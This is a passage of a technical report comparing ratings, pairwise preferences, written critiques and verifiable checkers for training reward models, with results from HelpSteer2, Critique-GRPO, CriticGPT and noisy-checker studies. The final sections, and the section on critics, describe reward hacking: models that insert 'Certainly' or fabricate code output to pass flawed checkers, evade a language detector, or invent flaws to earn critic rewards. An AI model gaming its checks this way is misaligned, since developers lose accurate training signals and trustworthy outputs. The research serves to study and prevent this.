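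Squared error treats the ratings as evenly spaced, so the step from 1 to 2 counts as much as the step from 4 to 5, even if only the second separates an answer with a false claim from one without. It also averages ratings when raters disagree. If half the raters spot an error and give 0 while the other half miss it and give 4, the best prediction is 2, the same as for an answer that everyone considers mediocre and rates 2.

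### Three raters and the best case for pairs

Suppose three raters agree that an answer without errors is one point better than an answer with a small error, but differ in how strict they are:

| Rater | Answer with an error | Answer without errors |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 2 | 3 |
| Moderate | 3 | 4 |
| Lenient | 4 | 5 |

If the lenient rater scores only the flawed answer and the strict rater scores only the clean one, the flawed answer gets the higher score. When a developer assigns each answer to one of the three raters at random, this happens in one case out of nine, and the two answers tie in another two. A single rater who grows stricter over a long day can produce the same error.

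Comparing the answers within one rater removes the problem. Write rater $k$'s score as $q(y)+b_k$, where $q(y)$ is the quality of the answer and $b_k$ the rater's leniency. Then

$$\big(q(y_1)+b_k\big)-\big(q(y_2)+b_k\big)=q(y_1)-q(y_2),$$

and all three raters agree on a difference of one point. This is probably the best argument for pairwise feedback. But the subtraction that removes the rater's leniency also removes the level. Ratings of 2 and 3 could come from a strict rater with decent answers or a lenient rater with poor ones, and the difference is 1 either way.

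Comparing two answers cancels an annotator's leniency only if it is the same for both. Sun and colleagues derive the Bradley-Terry model while allowing an annotator's bias to depend on the answer as well as the person, but they assume that the difference between two such biases is random noise with a logistic distribution. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the same formula from a similar assumption about the difference between two uncertain quality scores. If most annotators prefer confident prose, that shared bias isn't noise of this kind, and the comparison doesn't remove it.

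A developer can reduce the effect of differences in leniency by averaging several raters. Another option is to have each rater score some answers whose correctness is already known, estimate $b_k$ from those scores, and subtract it without losing the level. For a property with ground truth, anchors should also leave less room for leniency, because whether 17 × 24 is 398 doesn't depend on how generous the rater feels. Raters will still differ in how carefully they check, but a careless rater misses errors in comparisons too.

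Experiments with simulated raters can leave this problem out. Metz and colleagues trained reward models for ten control tasks, such as making a virtual robot walk, and found that other types of feedback, including ratings, matched or surpassed comparisons. They produced the ratings by dividing the true returns into ten equal bins, so every simulated rating used the same scale. Their result counts against the claim that comparisons are better in general, but they didn't test ratings made on inconsistent scales, where comparisons should help most.

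### Ratings and pairs from the same people

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin et al., 2024) made the first comparison of the two approaches on matched data. It used HelpSteer2, an existing NVIDIA dataset of about 10,000 prompts with two answers each. Three to five annotators per prompt rated each answer on five-level scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, then marked one answer as slightly better, better or much better than the other. They couldn't declare a tie, but they could mark both answers as invalid.

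The guidelines illustrate that last option with a question about the time in Singapore when it is 1 p.m. in San Francisco. One answer is 8 p.m. and the other is 10 p.m., but the correct time is 4 or 5 a.m. the next day, depending on daylight saving. The preference data leaves such cases out, but correctness ratings can record them as two low scores.

To get one preference per prompt, they averaged the three most similar marks. They dropped the 10% of prompts on which even these marks differed widely, and another 22% on which the average rounded to zero, leaving 7,118 pairs. On a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, the raw preferences scored 0.489, and the filtering raised this to 0.878. The helpfulness ratings had reached 0.791. People didn't easily agree on comparisons here, at least when the strength of the preference counted.

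Ratings and preferences also differed from each other. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) defines a test that converts two ratings into a win, a loss or a tie and checks whether a direct comparison gives the same result. In HelpSteer2, when two answers had the same helpfulness score, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. On another 7.4% of prompts, the ratings differed but the preferences averaged out to a tie. Together, these figures imply that about one prompt in five had a winner in one format and a tie in the other. The disagreement might have been greater in separate sessions, since annotators gave their ratings just before their preferences.

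Wang and colleagues then trained reward models from Llama 3.1 70B and tested them on RewardBench, which counts how often the better of two answers gets the higher score:

| Training | Overall | Mathematics and code |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on all five ratings | 92.4 | 95.1 |
| Regression on helpfulness only | 93.0 | 95.8 |
| Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 97.9 |
| Bradley-Terry, weighted by strength of preference | 92.7 | 96.0 |
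| Regression on helpfulness, then weighted Bradley-Terry | 93.7 | 96.7 |

The paper concludes that the format matters little as long as the training loss uses all the information in the annotations, including the strength of a preference. Combining the formats worked best. Replacing the second stage's preferences with pairs derived from the helpfulness ratings lowered the score to 92.9, so the improvement seems to come from something in the direct comparisons that the ratings lacked.

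The improvement is small, however. Removing 42 prompts that overlapped with RewardBench reduced the combined model's score from 93.7 to 93.3, only 0.3 points above regression alone. Wang and colleagues also picked the best of several saved versions of each model by its RewardBench score, which makes differences of less than a point hard to interpret.

Direct comparisons had a clearer advantage when used to train a policy with DPO. The policy trained on pairs that people had compared directly scored 52.8 on Arena Hard and 40.4 on AlpacaEval, while the one trained on pairs derived from ratings scored 47.7 and 32.6. Both tests measure general helpfulness as judged by GPT-4 Turbo, so the results show that ratings can miss differences worth learning, but they don't show that these differences concern correctness.

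Training on ratings produced scores that were easier to interpret. The regression model's predictions typically stayed between 0 ("not helpful") and 4 ("perfectly helpful"). The final combined model, which also included an extrapolation step, gave scores from −33.5 to 2.7, and an answer that scored −15 was as likely to be the better of its pair as the worse. This model had started out as a regression model, so the later training had erased the scale it learned from the ratings. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend regression for filtering data, because a fixed cutoff doesn't work with Bradley-Terry scores. For RLHF, they consider Bradley-Terry models the most suitable because they were the most accurate, with regression a close second.

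### Forty smaller models

A year later, the two formats no longer looked equal. Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, trained 40 chat models with 0.5 to 10 billion parameters on the same two sets of annotations. Regression usually did much better on RewardBench. These are some of the results:

| Starting model | Overall, regression | Overall, Bradley-Terry | Mathematics and code, regression | Mathematics and code, Bradley-Terry |
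|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 88.1 | 72.3 | 94.3 | 83.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86.5 | 76.1 | 90.7 | 74.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.2 | 68.7 | 84.7 | 65.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.7 | 81.3 |
| Phi-3-small | 72.4 | 74.1 | 57.0 | 75.8 |

Ahrabian and colleagues call the comparison fair because the answers are the same, but they caution that the preference data excludes pairs that annotators couldn't tell apart, since the Bradley-Terry model doesn't allow ties. The ratings include those answers.

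The Bradley-Terry models also had less training. They went through fewer than 7,000 training pairs once, in batches of 64, for about 106 updates, while the regression models went through roughly 20,000 rated answers twice, for about 600 updates. Some of the Bradley-Terry models had evidently learned very little. Llama 3.2 3B, for example, scored 56.9 on a test where guessing gives 50. A single pass was reasonable because Wang and colleagues had found that further passes led to overfitting, but it means the comparison partly measures how much a small model can learn from a small dataset.

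Ahrabian and colleagues also report that the gap is smaller for stronger models, and give Gemma 2 9B as an example. Their full results don't support this, since the gap is 15.8 points for Gemma 2 9B and 8.1 for the much smaller Gemma 2 2B. The near tie at 70 billion parameters still suggests that a strong enough starting model can do without the extra data. For a developer with a small model and a few thousand annotated prompts, ratings look like the safer choice.

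### Graded preferences, ties and classifiers

Several methods keep the comparison but record more than a winner. Wang and colleagues tried two ways to use the strength $m$ of a preference, from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better". If $\Delta$ is the score of the preferred answer minus that of the other, the losses are

$$-\log\sigma(\Delta-m)\qquad\text{and}\qquad -m\log\sigma(\Delta).$$

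The first version pushes the model toward a gap of about $m$ or more. The second has the same effect as including the pair $m$ times. For a "much better" pair that the model already ranks correctly with a gap of 1, the plain loss is 0.31, the first version's is 2.13 and the second's is 0.94. The first version scored 91.5 overall, no better than plain Bradley-Terry training. The second is the weighted version in the results table above. Neither version improved on the plain loss for mathematics and code.

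Preference strength can carry some information about correctness if the guidelines define it that way. In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators were to use "slightly better" only when the answers didn't differ in correctness, so a developer interested in correctness could leave those pairs out. "Much better" is less useful because it also covers major differences in readability, both there and in the later HelpSteer3 guidelines.

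Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, turn the verbal marks into numbers between 0 and 1. A clear win for the first answer is 1, a tie is 0.5, and "slightly better" might be 0.75. With $\Delta$ now standing for the first answer's score minus the second's, the loss for a label $z$ is

$$-z\log\sigma(\Delta)-(1-z)\log\sigma(-\Delta).$$

It is smallest when $\sigma(\Delta)=z$, so a label of 0.75 aims for a gap of 1.1. Liu and colleagues prove that finer labels reduce a standard bound on overfitting, provided that the labels match the population's preferences on average. They tested this with labels from a large reward model, so the condition held by construction. Accuracy on RewardBench rose mostly with the first additional level:

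| Labels | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Win or loss | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| With ties | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

In a separate test with a fixed number of pairs, making a quarter of them ties raised Gemma's accuracy from 83.2% to 84.9% and left Llama's almost unchanged. Training on ties alone taught the models nothing useful.

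Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the answer. This definition is a problem for checkable properties because the label, like a Bradley-Terry gap, then records how many people agree rather than how serious an error is.

Sun and colleagues train an ordinary classifier on single answers, but its labels still come from pairwise comparisons. They split each pair, label the winner 1 and the loser 0, and train the classifier to predict the label from one answer at a time. Its log-odds then serve as the reward. In tests with simulated annotators, where the reward was used to choose the best of 500 answers, Bradley-Terry training did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, and the classifier was more robust when more were. One answer in each pair gets a 1 even if both are false, so the classifier estimates how often an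 answer would win, not whether it is right. If the labels are a checker's marks instead of wins and losses, the same method produces an outcome reward model, which needs no pairs.

### Separate questions for separate properties

A rubric divides an overall rating into yes-or-no questions. For a medical answer, the questions might be whether the dose is right (worth 5 points), whether the answer mentions a dangerous interaction (3 points) and whether a patient could understand it (1 point). An answer that gets only the dose wrong earns 4 points out of 9. The developer can see which item failed and change the points without collecting new labels. The developer can also set the total to zero whenever the dose is wrong. An overall rating doesn't allow this, because the rater has already weighed the properties against each other.

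Narrow questions don't make raters look more carefully, though. The crowdworkers in the study by Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo answered a yes-or-no question about factual errors and still missed most of the errors in assertive answers. The model judges in the Australian legal study usually agreed on correctness, but they had a reference answer. The difference suggests that the information raters have matters at least as much as how narrowly the developer phrases the question, although the two studies differ in many other ways.

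Separate ratings also didn't help much in HelpSteer2. The model trained on all five properties, including correctness, did slightly worse on mathematics and code than the one trained only on helpfulness (95.1 against 95.8). But the test used a weighted sum of the five predictions and didn't measure how accurately the model predicted the correctness of a single answer, which is the main reason to want a separate rating.

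### What the comparisons say about correctness

Most of these experiments measure general helpfulness. Their best evidence on checkable properties comes from RewardBench's mathematics and code category, where the results are inconsistent. At 70 billion parameters, plain Bradley-Terry training scored highest, with 97.9 against 95.8 for regression on helpfulness. Among the 40 smaller models, regression often scored much higher, but Bradley-Terry training scored higher for at least six. The category's mathematics problems are also a weak test of correctness, because their right answers had a different format from the wrong ones.

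RewardBench measures only whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher, so it doesn't test the level of the scores, which ratings are supposed to restore. Testing whether they do would mean training models on each format, fixing a cutoff, and counting the false answers that score above it and the true answers that score below it.

Until someone runs that test, the choice depends mostly on the property. If it has only two states, a yes-or-no label records it fully, with no scale that could drift. A graded score makes sense when the property has real degrees that code can compute, such as the share of tests a program passes. A model's rating from 0 to 10 is riskier. In the factuality experiments, the policy learned to exploit the judge's stylistic preferences.

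Comparisons can then rank attempts that the checker scores the same. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a method for software agents that groups attempts at a task by outcome and compares them only within a group. It fits a Bradley-Terry model to turn the results into scores. For a group of eight, it needs at most 20 of the 28 possible comparisons. If a developer adds such scores as a bonus smaller than the reward for success, a failed attempt can never outscore a successful one.

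## Written critiques

A score can show that an answer is wrong, but not which line needs changing. A written critique can locate the error, explain it and supply a correction. Suppose a model has to find the perimeter of a rectangle that is 3 cm longer than it is wide and has an area of 40 cm². It writes:

1. Let the width be $w$, so the length is $w+3$.
2. The area gives $w(w+3)=40$.
3. Expanding gives $w^2+3w=40$.
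4. Therefore $w^2+3w-40=0$.
5. The numbers 8 and −5 have the product −40 and the sum 3.
6. Therefore $(w-8)(w+5)=0$.
7. So $w=8$ or $w=-5$.
8. A width is positive, so $w=8$.
9. The length is 11.
10. The perimeter is $2(8+11)=38$ cm.

The right answer is 26 cm. Step 6 reverses the signs, and the last four steps follow correctly from it. A checker that compares the derivation's answer of 38 with 26 gives it a 0, the same score as a blank page. In a preference pair, the derivation is rejected against a correct solution but probably chosen over one that starts from $w+(w+3)=40$. A critique might read: "Step 6 reverses the signs, because $(w-8)(w+5)$ expands to $w^2-3w-40$. The factors should be $(w+8)(w-5)$, so the width is 5."

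GRPO gives every word of an answer the same advantage, so a reward of 0 penalizes five correct steps as much as the wrong step that follows them. But if every answer in a group begins with the same five steps, the positive and negative updates to those steps roughly cancel, and the net update acts on the part where the answers differ. Right-or-wrong rewards can therefore locate an error statistically, as long as the model sometimes solves the problem, while a critique can locate it from one failed attempt.

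*Critique-GRPO* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimates how many attempts written critiques could save. Suppose a solution has ten steps with four options at each. A learner told only whether the whole solution is right may have to try all $4^{10}$ combinations, more than a million. If a critique names the first wrong step, the learner can fix the steps in order, in at most 4 × 10 = 40 attempts. If the critique also supplies the correction, about ten attempts are enough. These figures assume a critic that never errs and a learner that guesses blindly, so the real saving is much smaller.

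### Revising answers to problems the model never solves

Zhang and colleagues also tried critiques on a real model, Qwen2.5 7B. After reinforcement learning, it still failed all four attempts at 29% of its training problems. They showed the model its failed solutions with one of three comments and asked it to revise them. When the comment said only that the solution was incorrect, the model solved 7.1% of these problems. Adding the correct final answer did not help (6.9%). The model solved 55.4% with a step-by-step critique, although only 60% of those critiques counted as valid.

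Such revisions can become training data:

1. The model samples several answers to a problem, and a checker or critic marks them.
2. If all are wrong, the critic writes a critique of each, and the model revises its answer with the critique in the prompt.
3. The developer adds some of the revisions to the group, choosing correct ones first.
4. The update treats each revision as an answer to the original problem, without the critique, so that the model learns to write it unaided.

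The revision prompt in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) tells the model to write a fresh solution without mentioning the critique or its earlier attempt.

This procedure gives GRPO something to learn from when every original answer scores 0. Zhang and colleagues report these average scores for Qwen2.5 7B on eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge:

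| Training | Average |
|---|---|
| None | 32.0 |
| SFT on critiques | 34.8 |
| SFT on correct revisions | 35.2 |
| GRPO | 41.2 |
| GRPO without the drift penalty | 42.7 |
| GRPO, then SFT on revisions | 43.2 |
| Critique-GRPO, "incorrect" only | 44.6 |
| Critique-GRPO, "incorrect" and the right answer | 45.3 |
| Critique-GRPO, step-by-step critique | 47.1 |

The 2.5-point gap between the "incorrect" version and the step-by-step version is the fairest measure of what the critique's content adds, but it is fragile. Nearly three-quarters of it comes from two small competition tests, where it amounts to five more problems solved. The two versions also differ in the source of the label, because the critic's verdict supplied the reward in the step-by-step version.

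The researchers added the parts of their method one at a time. Adding one random revision to each group raised the average by 0.6 points, and choosing better revisions raised it by another 0.7. The largest gain, 3.1 points, came from giving extra weight to words in the revisions that the model would rarely write itself. That weighting requires revisions, but the critiques evidently helped little until the training method made good use of them.

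The critic doesn't have to be a stronger model. Qwen3 8B averaged 68.1 when it learned from critiques it wrote of its own answers and 68.3 with the standard critic, compared with 63.8 for GRPO.

A developer can also turn a critique into rewards for parts of an answer. In the rectangle problem, steps 1 to 5 might each earn a 1 and step 6 a 0, while the later steps go unscored because they build on the error. The token-level rewards for secure code work in a similar way. There is little evidence from mathematics on whether critiques work better as text or as rewards. Critique-GRPO reached 84.2% on MATH-500 with 4,000 training problems, while PRIME-Zero, which used rewards throughout each answer, reached 81.4% with 46,000. But Zhang and colleagues took the second figure from another paper, and PRIME-Zero didn't derive its rewards from critiques. A proper test would compare training on the same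 critiques as text and as numbers.

### Critics that help people find bugs

Critiques can also help whoever judges the answers. OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to comment on code written by ChatGPT (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). To give the model known errors to find, contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's programs and described each one as if they had caught it in review. They also checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three tries. The same contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered program, and OpenAI trained a reward model on their judgments.

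CriticGPT learned from comparisons, but the contractors making them knew where the bug was. They agreed with each other more when they had a description of a known bug. Critics trained without the inserted bugs did much worse. Comparisons seem to work considerably better for a checkable property when the judge already has the answer.

Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases when the errors were ChatGPT's own, and in over 80% when the bugs had been inserted. CriticGPT also caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than people did. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program, though some were unfamiliar with the software library involved.

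OpenAI also ran the critic on training answers that one person had rated flawless, most of which weren't code. When the critic reported a problem, a second person who read the critique lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second raters gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. This comparison is somewhat biased in the critic's favor, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged.

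CriticGPT also invented bugs much more often than people did. Its longer critiques caught more real errors but contained more false ones. People who edited its comments wrote critiques about as complete as the model's own, with fewer invented bugs. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Unveils CriticGPT*, reviewers preferred these joint critiques to those of unassisted people more than 60% of the time. McAleese and colleagues didn't test whether the better reviews led to a better model, because it would have cost too much. They assumed that catching more bugs would improve the training data.

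A successor was in everyday use by 2025. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a reviewer that can read a whole project and run its code. With both abilities, GPT-5 caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms than when it saw only the changed lines. The team wanted each comment to be worth a programmer's time. If a comment is correct with probability $p$, its expected value is

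$$p\,C_{\text{saved}}-C_{\text{check}}-(1-p)\,C_{\text{false}}.$$

If a missed bug wastes an hour, checking a comment takes five minutes and a false alarm wastes another ten, a comment is worthwhile when the probability $p$ that it is correct exceeds about 21%. The reviewer commented on 36% of the code changes that OpenAI's coding agent wrote entirely on its own, and 46% of those comments led the author to change the code. The other 54% weren't necessarily false, since an author can ignore a valid comment.

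For training, Trębacz and colleagues accept more false alarms to catch more errors. This is reasonable if the critique only lowers a score. But if the model has to revise its program in response, a false alarm can also lead it to break working code.

### Reward models that write before they choose

A reward model can write its own critique before it gives a verdict. One way to train it is to have it imitate people's written reasons. Wang and colleagues tried this in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, using the justifications that annotators had written for their choices. Llama 3.1 70B learned to write a justification followed by a sentence naming the better answer. For comparison, the researchers trained other versions on only that sentence or on a bare "1" or "2". These are the results on RewardBench:

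| What the model learned to write | Overall | Mathematics and code |
|---|---|---|
| No training, used as a judge | 84.0 | 86.0 |
| Justification and verdict sentence | 88.1 | 84.9 |
| Verdict sentence | 88.4 | 85.3 |
| Bare label | 90.0 | 90.9 |

Training on the reasons and the verdict sentence worked no better than training on the verdict sentence alone, and training on the bare label worked better than either. Models that scored each answer separately did better still, with overall scores of 91.5 to 94.1. On mathematics and code, the model trained on justifications scored slightly below the untrained one. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model can work out for itself why one answer is better, and that this may be more effective than copying people's explanations. They caution that the dataset had only about 6,600 training tasks, mostly on general subjects, and that annotators wrote in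 free form. Using up to three justifications per task instead of one raised the overall score from 86.1 to 88.1.

Another approach lets the model write its own critique and rewards it when the verdict matches the human label. This works less well than rewarding correct answers in mathematics, because there are only two possible verdicts. Suppose a judge finds the real reason half of the time and otherwise guesses. It will be right in 75% of cases, and a third of its correct verdicts will be lucky guesses. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found flawed critiques in 26% of correct verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% from a specialised 7-billion-parameter reward model. When models solved mathematics problems, correct answers with invalid reasoning were very rare. The study counted a critique as flawed if its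 main points didn't sufficiently match a human critique, so some may have raised valid points that the person missed.

Training a judge model on verdicts alone can make its reasons worse. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu et al., 2026) gives an example in which each advertisement had a limit of 100 characters. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the right response, but o3 checked the lengths, while o3-mini relied on the heading "Under 100 Characters". The researchers also trained Qwen3 30B as a judge. Before training, it gave about 25% of the reasons that people had given, and after training on verdicts alone, it gave 21%. The share of its reasons in which it praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%.

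Another version of the model was trained with a reward that multiplied the correctness of its verdict by its agreement with human reasons. The share of human reasons it gave rose to 37%. Its accuracy on JudgeBench was 82.0%, against 75.7% for training on verdicts alone. On RM-Bench, it judged code more accurately (84.4% against 81.3%) but not mathematics (95.5% against 95.9%). A smaller model improved on both. The human justifications came from HelpSteer3 and were shorter than those in HelpSteer2-Preference, so richer text doesn't explain why they helped here. Using them to check the model's own reasons may work better than having the model copy them, although the models and amounts of data also differed.

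Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, compared both uses directly. They had 60,000 preference pairs, of which 12,000 came with human critiques. Their own method trains a helper model to turn human critiques into checklists of points that a good critique should make. It then writes checklists for the other pairs too. If a new critique gets $m$ points right, leaves out $u$ and misstates $e$, its quality is

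$$q=\frac{2m}{2m+u+2e}.$$

A critique with three points right, one missing and one misstated scores 0.67. This quality score is a bonus that the reward model earns only if its verdict is correct. The table shows average accuracy on seven tests:

| Training | Qwen3 4B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| Imitating the human critiques | 61.4 | 65.2 |
| Reward for the verdict | 65.9 | 67.4 |
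| Reward for the verdict and matching human reasons | 65.9 | 66.6 |
| Reward for the verdict and checklist | 69.2 | 70.3 |

Imitation and matching both used only the 12,000 pairs with critiques, and matching did better for both models. Matching didn't beat rewarding the verdict alone, but the verdict reward used five times as many pairs. The checklists gave the best results, though their gains were mostly outside the subjects of this report. For Qwen3 4B, they added about 6 points over the verdict reward on a test of instruction following and about 5 on a test of writing quality, but only 1.3 on RM-Bench, which includes mathematics and code.

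More accurate critiques seem to help with code. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* used two reward models to choose the best of several programs on HumanEval+. As the number of programs increased from two to eight, accuracy fell from 76.3% to 75.0% with the model trained only on verdicts, but rose from 77.0% to 86.0% with the model also trained on human critiques. On MATH-500, with eight solutions to choose from, the difference between the models was only 1.6 points.

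### When the critique is false

The main objection to critiques is that a critique is a claim and may be wrong. Suppose a critic of the rectangle derivation objects to step 3, which is correct, and misses the error in step 6, but still gives the whole solution a 0. The score is right, so a developer who rewards the critic for its scores will also reinforce the false objection. A model that follows the objection will replace a correct line and leave the error in place.

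In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) found this weakness when they trained a critic for mathematical proofs. The critic lists the problems in a proof and gives it a score $s'$ of 0, 0.5 or 1. Its reward is $1-|s'-s|$, where $s$ is the score experts gave the proof. The critic can therefore get the full reward for a flawed proof by giving the right score but inventing the flaws. The researchers had experts grade the critic's reports on whether the reported flaws exist and justify the score, and trained a second model to predict these grades. They then multiplied the critic's reward by the predicted grade.

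The average grade of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the critic scored proofs as accurately as before. But the second model supplied both the training reward and the final grades, so some of the rise could be reward hacking. Better evidence comes from the proof-writing model that learned from this critic. Mathematical experts judged that it had fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, using many rounds of critique and revision.

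That model also had to critique its own proofs honestly. Its reward was 0.76 times the proof's score plus 0.24 times the quality of its self-assessment. If a proof deserves a 0, the model receives nothing for claiming it is perfect and 0.24 for admitting the failure and identifying the real flaws.

A critique can also be judged by whether it leads to a better answer. *RefCritic* (2025) rewards a mathematics critic for a correct verdict and for improving the revised solution. This check is noisy, because a model may fix its mistake despite bad advice or fail to use good advice. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the model solved 7% of the problems it had been stuck on when told only "incorrect".

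A precise critique is often much easier to check than the answer it criticises. A reader can confirm the objection to step 6 just by expanding $(w-8)(w+5)$, and a claimed bug can come with an input that makes the program fail. Shao and colleagues also found it easier to review reported flaws than to find them. In their last two rounds of training, they replaced human labels with many automatic critiques of each proof and checked every reported flaw. If the checks confirmed none of the flaws, they labelled the proof correct, although all the critics could have missed the same error.

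## When the checker is wrong or missing

A verifiable reward records a checker's verdict on an answer, and the verdict can be wrong. Suppose a model solves a hard problem 5% of the time, and the checker passes 10% of wrong answers and fails 20% of right ones. Of 1,000 sampled answers, 50 are right and 950 are wrong:

| | Checker passes | Checker fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 40 | 10 | 50 |
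| Wrong | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Of the 135 answers that earn the reward, 95 (about 70%) are wrong. Only a tenth of wrong answers earn the reward, compared with four-fifths of right ones, but wrong answers are far more common.

Pairs built from the same verdicts are no better. If the developer samples two answers at a time and keeps the pairs in which one passes and the other fails, the chosen answer is wrong with probability 95/135 and the rejected one with probability 855/865. The share of pairs that compare two wrong answers is therefore

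$$\frac{95}{135}\times\frac{855}{865}\approx 0.70.$$

Another 29% prefer a right answer to a wrong one, and just under 1% do the reverse. Changing the feedback format does not remove the checker's errors.

### Random errors weaken the signal

A model can still learn from this checker if the errors are random, meaning that they depend only on whether an answer is right. A right answer then earns 0.8 on average and a wrong one 0.1. If $\rho_+$ is the share of wrong answers that pass and $\rho_-$ the share of right answers that fail, the gap between the two averages is

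$$J=1-\rho_+-\rho_-,$$

which is 0.7 here. GRPO subtracts the average reward of 0.135, so a right answer has an expected advantage of 0.665 and a wrong one −0.035. With a perfect checker, the figures would be 0.95 and −0.05. Both have shrunk to 70% of their proper size, but they still point the right way.

The same factor applies to pairs. For one right and one wrong answer, the chance that the checker orders them correctly minus the chance that it reverses them is

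$$(1-\rho_-)(1-\rho_+)-\rho_-\rho_+=J.$$

The many pairs of two wrong answers push in random directions and cancel out on average, though they add noise.

If $J$ is 0, the checker passes right and wrong answers equally often, so the model learns nothing from it. If $J$ is negative, the model learns to give wrong answers. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of checker errors and found experiments that broadly agree with this. In one, Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, which gives a $J$ of 0.2. Qwen2.5 7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, against 75.9% with clean rewards, but it learned nothing when they reversed the rewards on 50% of the questions.

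The formula does not capture all the harm from checker errors, however. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed, even though $J$ was still 0.4. In a code experiment, the final score was 20.8 with a clean checker. With $J$ at 0.3, it was 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false passes.

Results from Qwen models may also make noisy rewards look less harmful than they are. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used Qwen. Qwen2.5-Math 7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from random rewards, nearly as much as the 29.1 points it gained from correct ones. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse with random rewards. Researchers still dispute the cause, but one explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each problem, it reproduced the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500, compared with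 3.8% for a Llama model.

### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Many real errors are systematic, which means they depend on some feature of the answer. Suppose the 95 wrong answers that pass are exactly the wrong ones that contain a certain phrase, and no right answer contains it. The error rates haven't changed, but an answer with the phrase now earns 1 every time, while a right answer still earns 0.8 on average. With the drift penalty described earlier and $\beta=0.1$, the best policy depends heavily on which kind of error the checker makes:

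| | Right | Wrong, with the phrase | Other wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 9.5% | 85.5% |
| After, random errors | 98.3% | 0.2% | 1.5% |
| After, systematic errors | 6.6% | 93.3% | under 0.1% |

Pairs would teach the phrase too, because an answer that contains it never loses.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, added errors like this to a perfect checker for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Without the added errors, their two small models improved from about 20% correct to about 90%. Moderate random errors delayed the improvement but barely changed the final accuracy.

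Gupta and Joshi report that when the checker also passed every answer containing the word "Certainly", accuracy stopped rising at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% without this flaw. The model opened its answers with the word, then did mostly correct arithmetic. Once nearly every answer passed, it could learn nothing more from the checker. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6% because the model wrote code it couldn't run and made up the output. Egashira and colleagues explain the difference by how the model already used each word. Rewarding a common trigger word leads to a plateau if answers containing it are better than average, but training collapses if they are worse.

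A checker with a lower error rate doesn't necessarily produce a better model. When the checker accepted every answer within a certain distance of the right value, the model's performance plateaued. When it accepted only the answers in that range that fell on one side of the right value, it passed fewer wrong answers at the start, but the model ended up worse, probably because it learned to overestimate or underestimate.

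False rejections did less damage. In an extreme test, the checker failed every correct answer written in English. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and the OLMo model learned to insert repeated English words that confused the language detector. Both then learned the arithmetic, but later than usual.

A model can find such a weakness without seeing the checker's code. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) points out that repeated rewards are enough. If some sampled answers happen to trigger the error, training makes similar answers more common. The damage therefore depends on whether the model ever produces the trigger, which makes it hard to predict from the checker alone.

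### How often real checkers err

Gupta and Joshi collected error rates for several checkers of mathematics. The last column below applies the opening calculation to each, again for a problem that the model solves 5% of the time:

| Checker | Right answers failed | Wrong answers passed | $J$ | Wrong among those passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-matching rules | 10.4% | 0% | 0.90 | 0% |
| Language model | 16.2% | 33.6% | 0.50 | 88% |
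| Reward model (AceMath 7B) | 39.2% | 2.0% | 0.59 | 38% |

The first two rows come from MATH-500. The third comes from a different test with artificially corrupted wrong answers, so it isn't directly comparable. The language model and the reward model have similar values of $J$, yet most of the answers one passes are wrong, compared with a minority of those the other passes.

Rule-based checkers reject correct answers mostly because of how the model writes them. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three widely used checkers on 8,000 solutions that GPT-4o had judged against the reference answers. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but the checkers also rejected about 14% of the correct answers, such as "180 minutes" where the reference was "3 hours". They rejected a larger share of correct answers from stronger models, which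 solve harder problems with more complicated answers.

They then had a small language model recheck the answers that the rules had rejected. Qwen2.5 7B averaged 57.3 on six mathematics tests when trained with this combined checker, and 55.0 when trained with the rules alone. So false rejections do lower the trained model's scores, and a developer can recover part of the loss.

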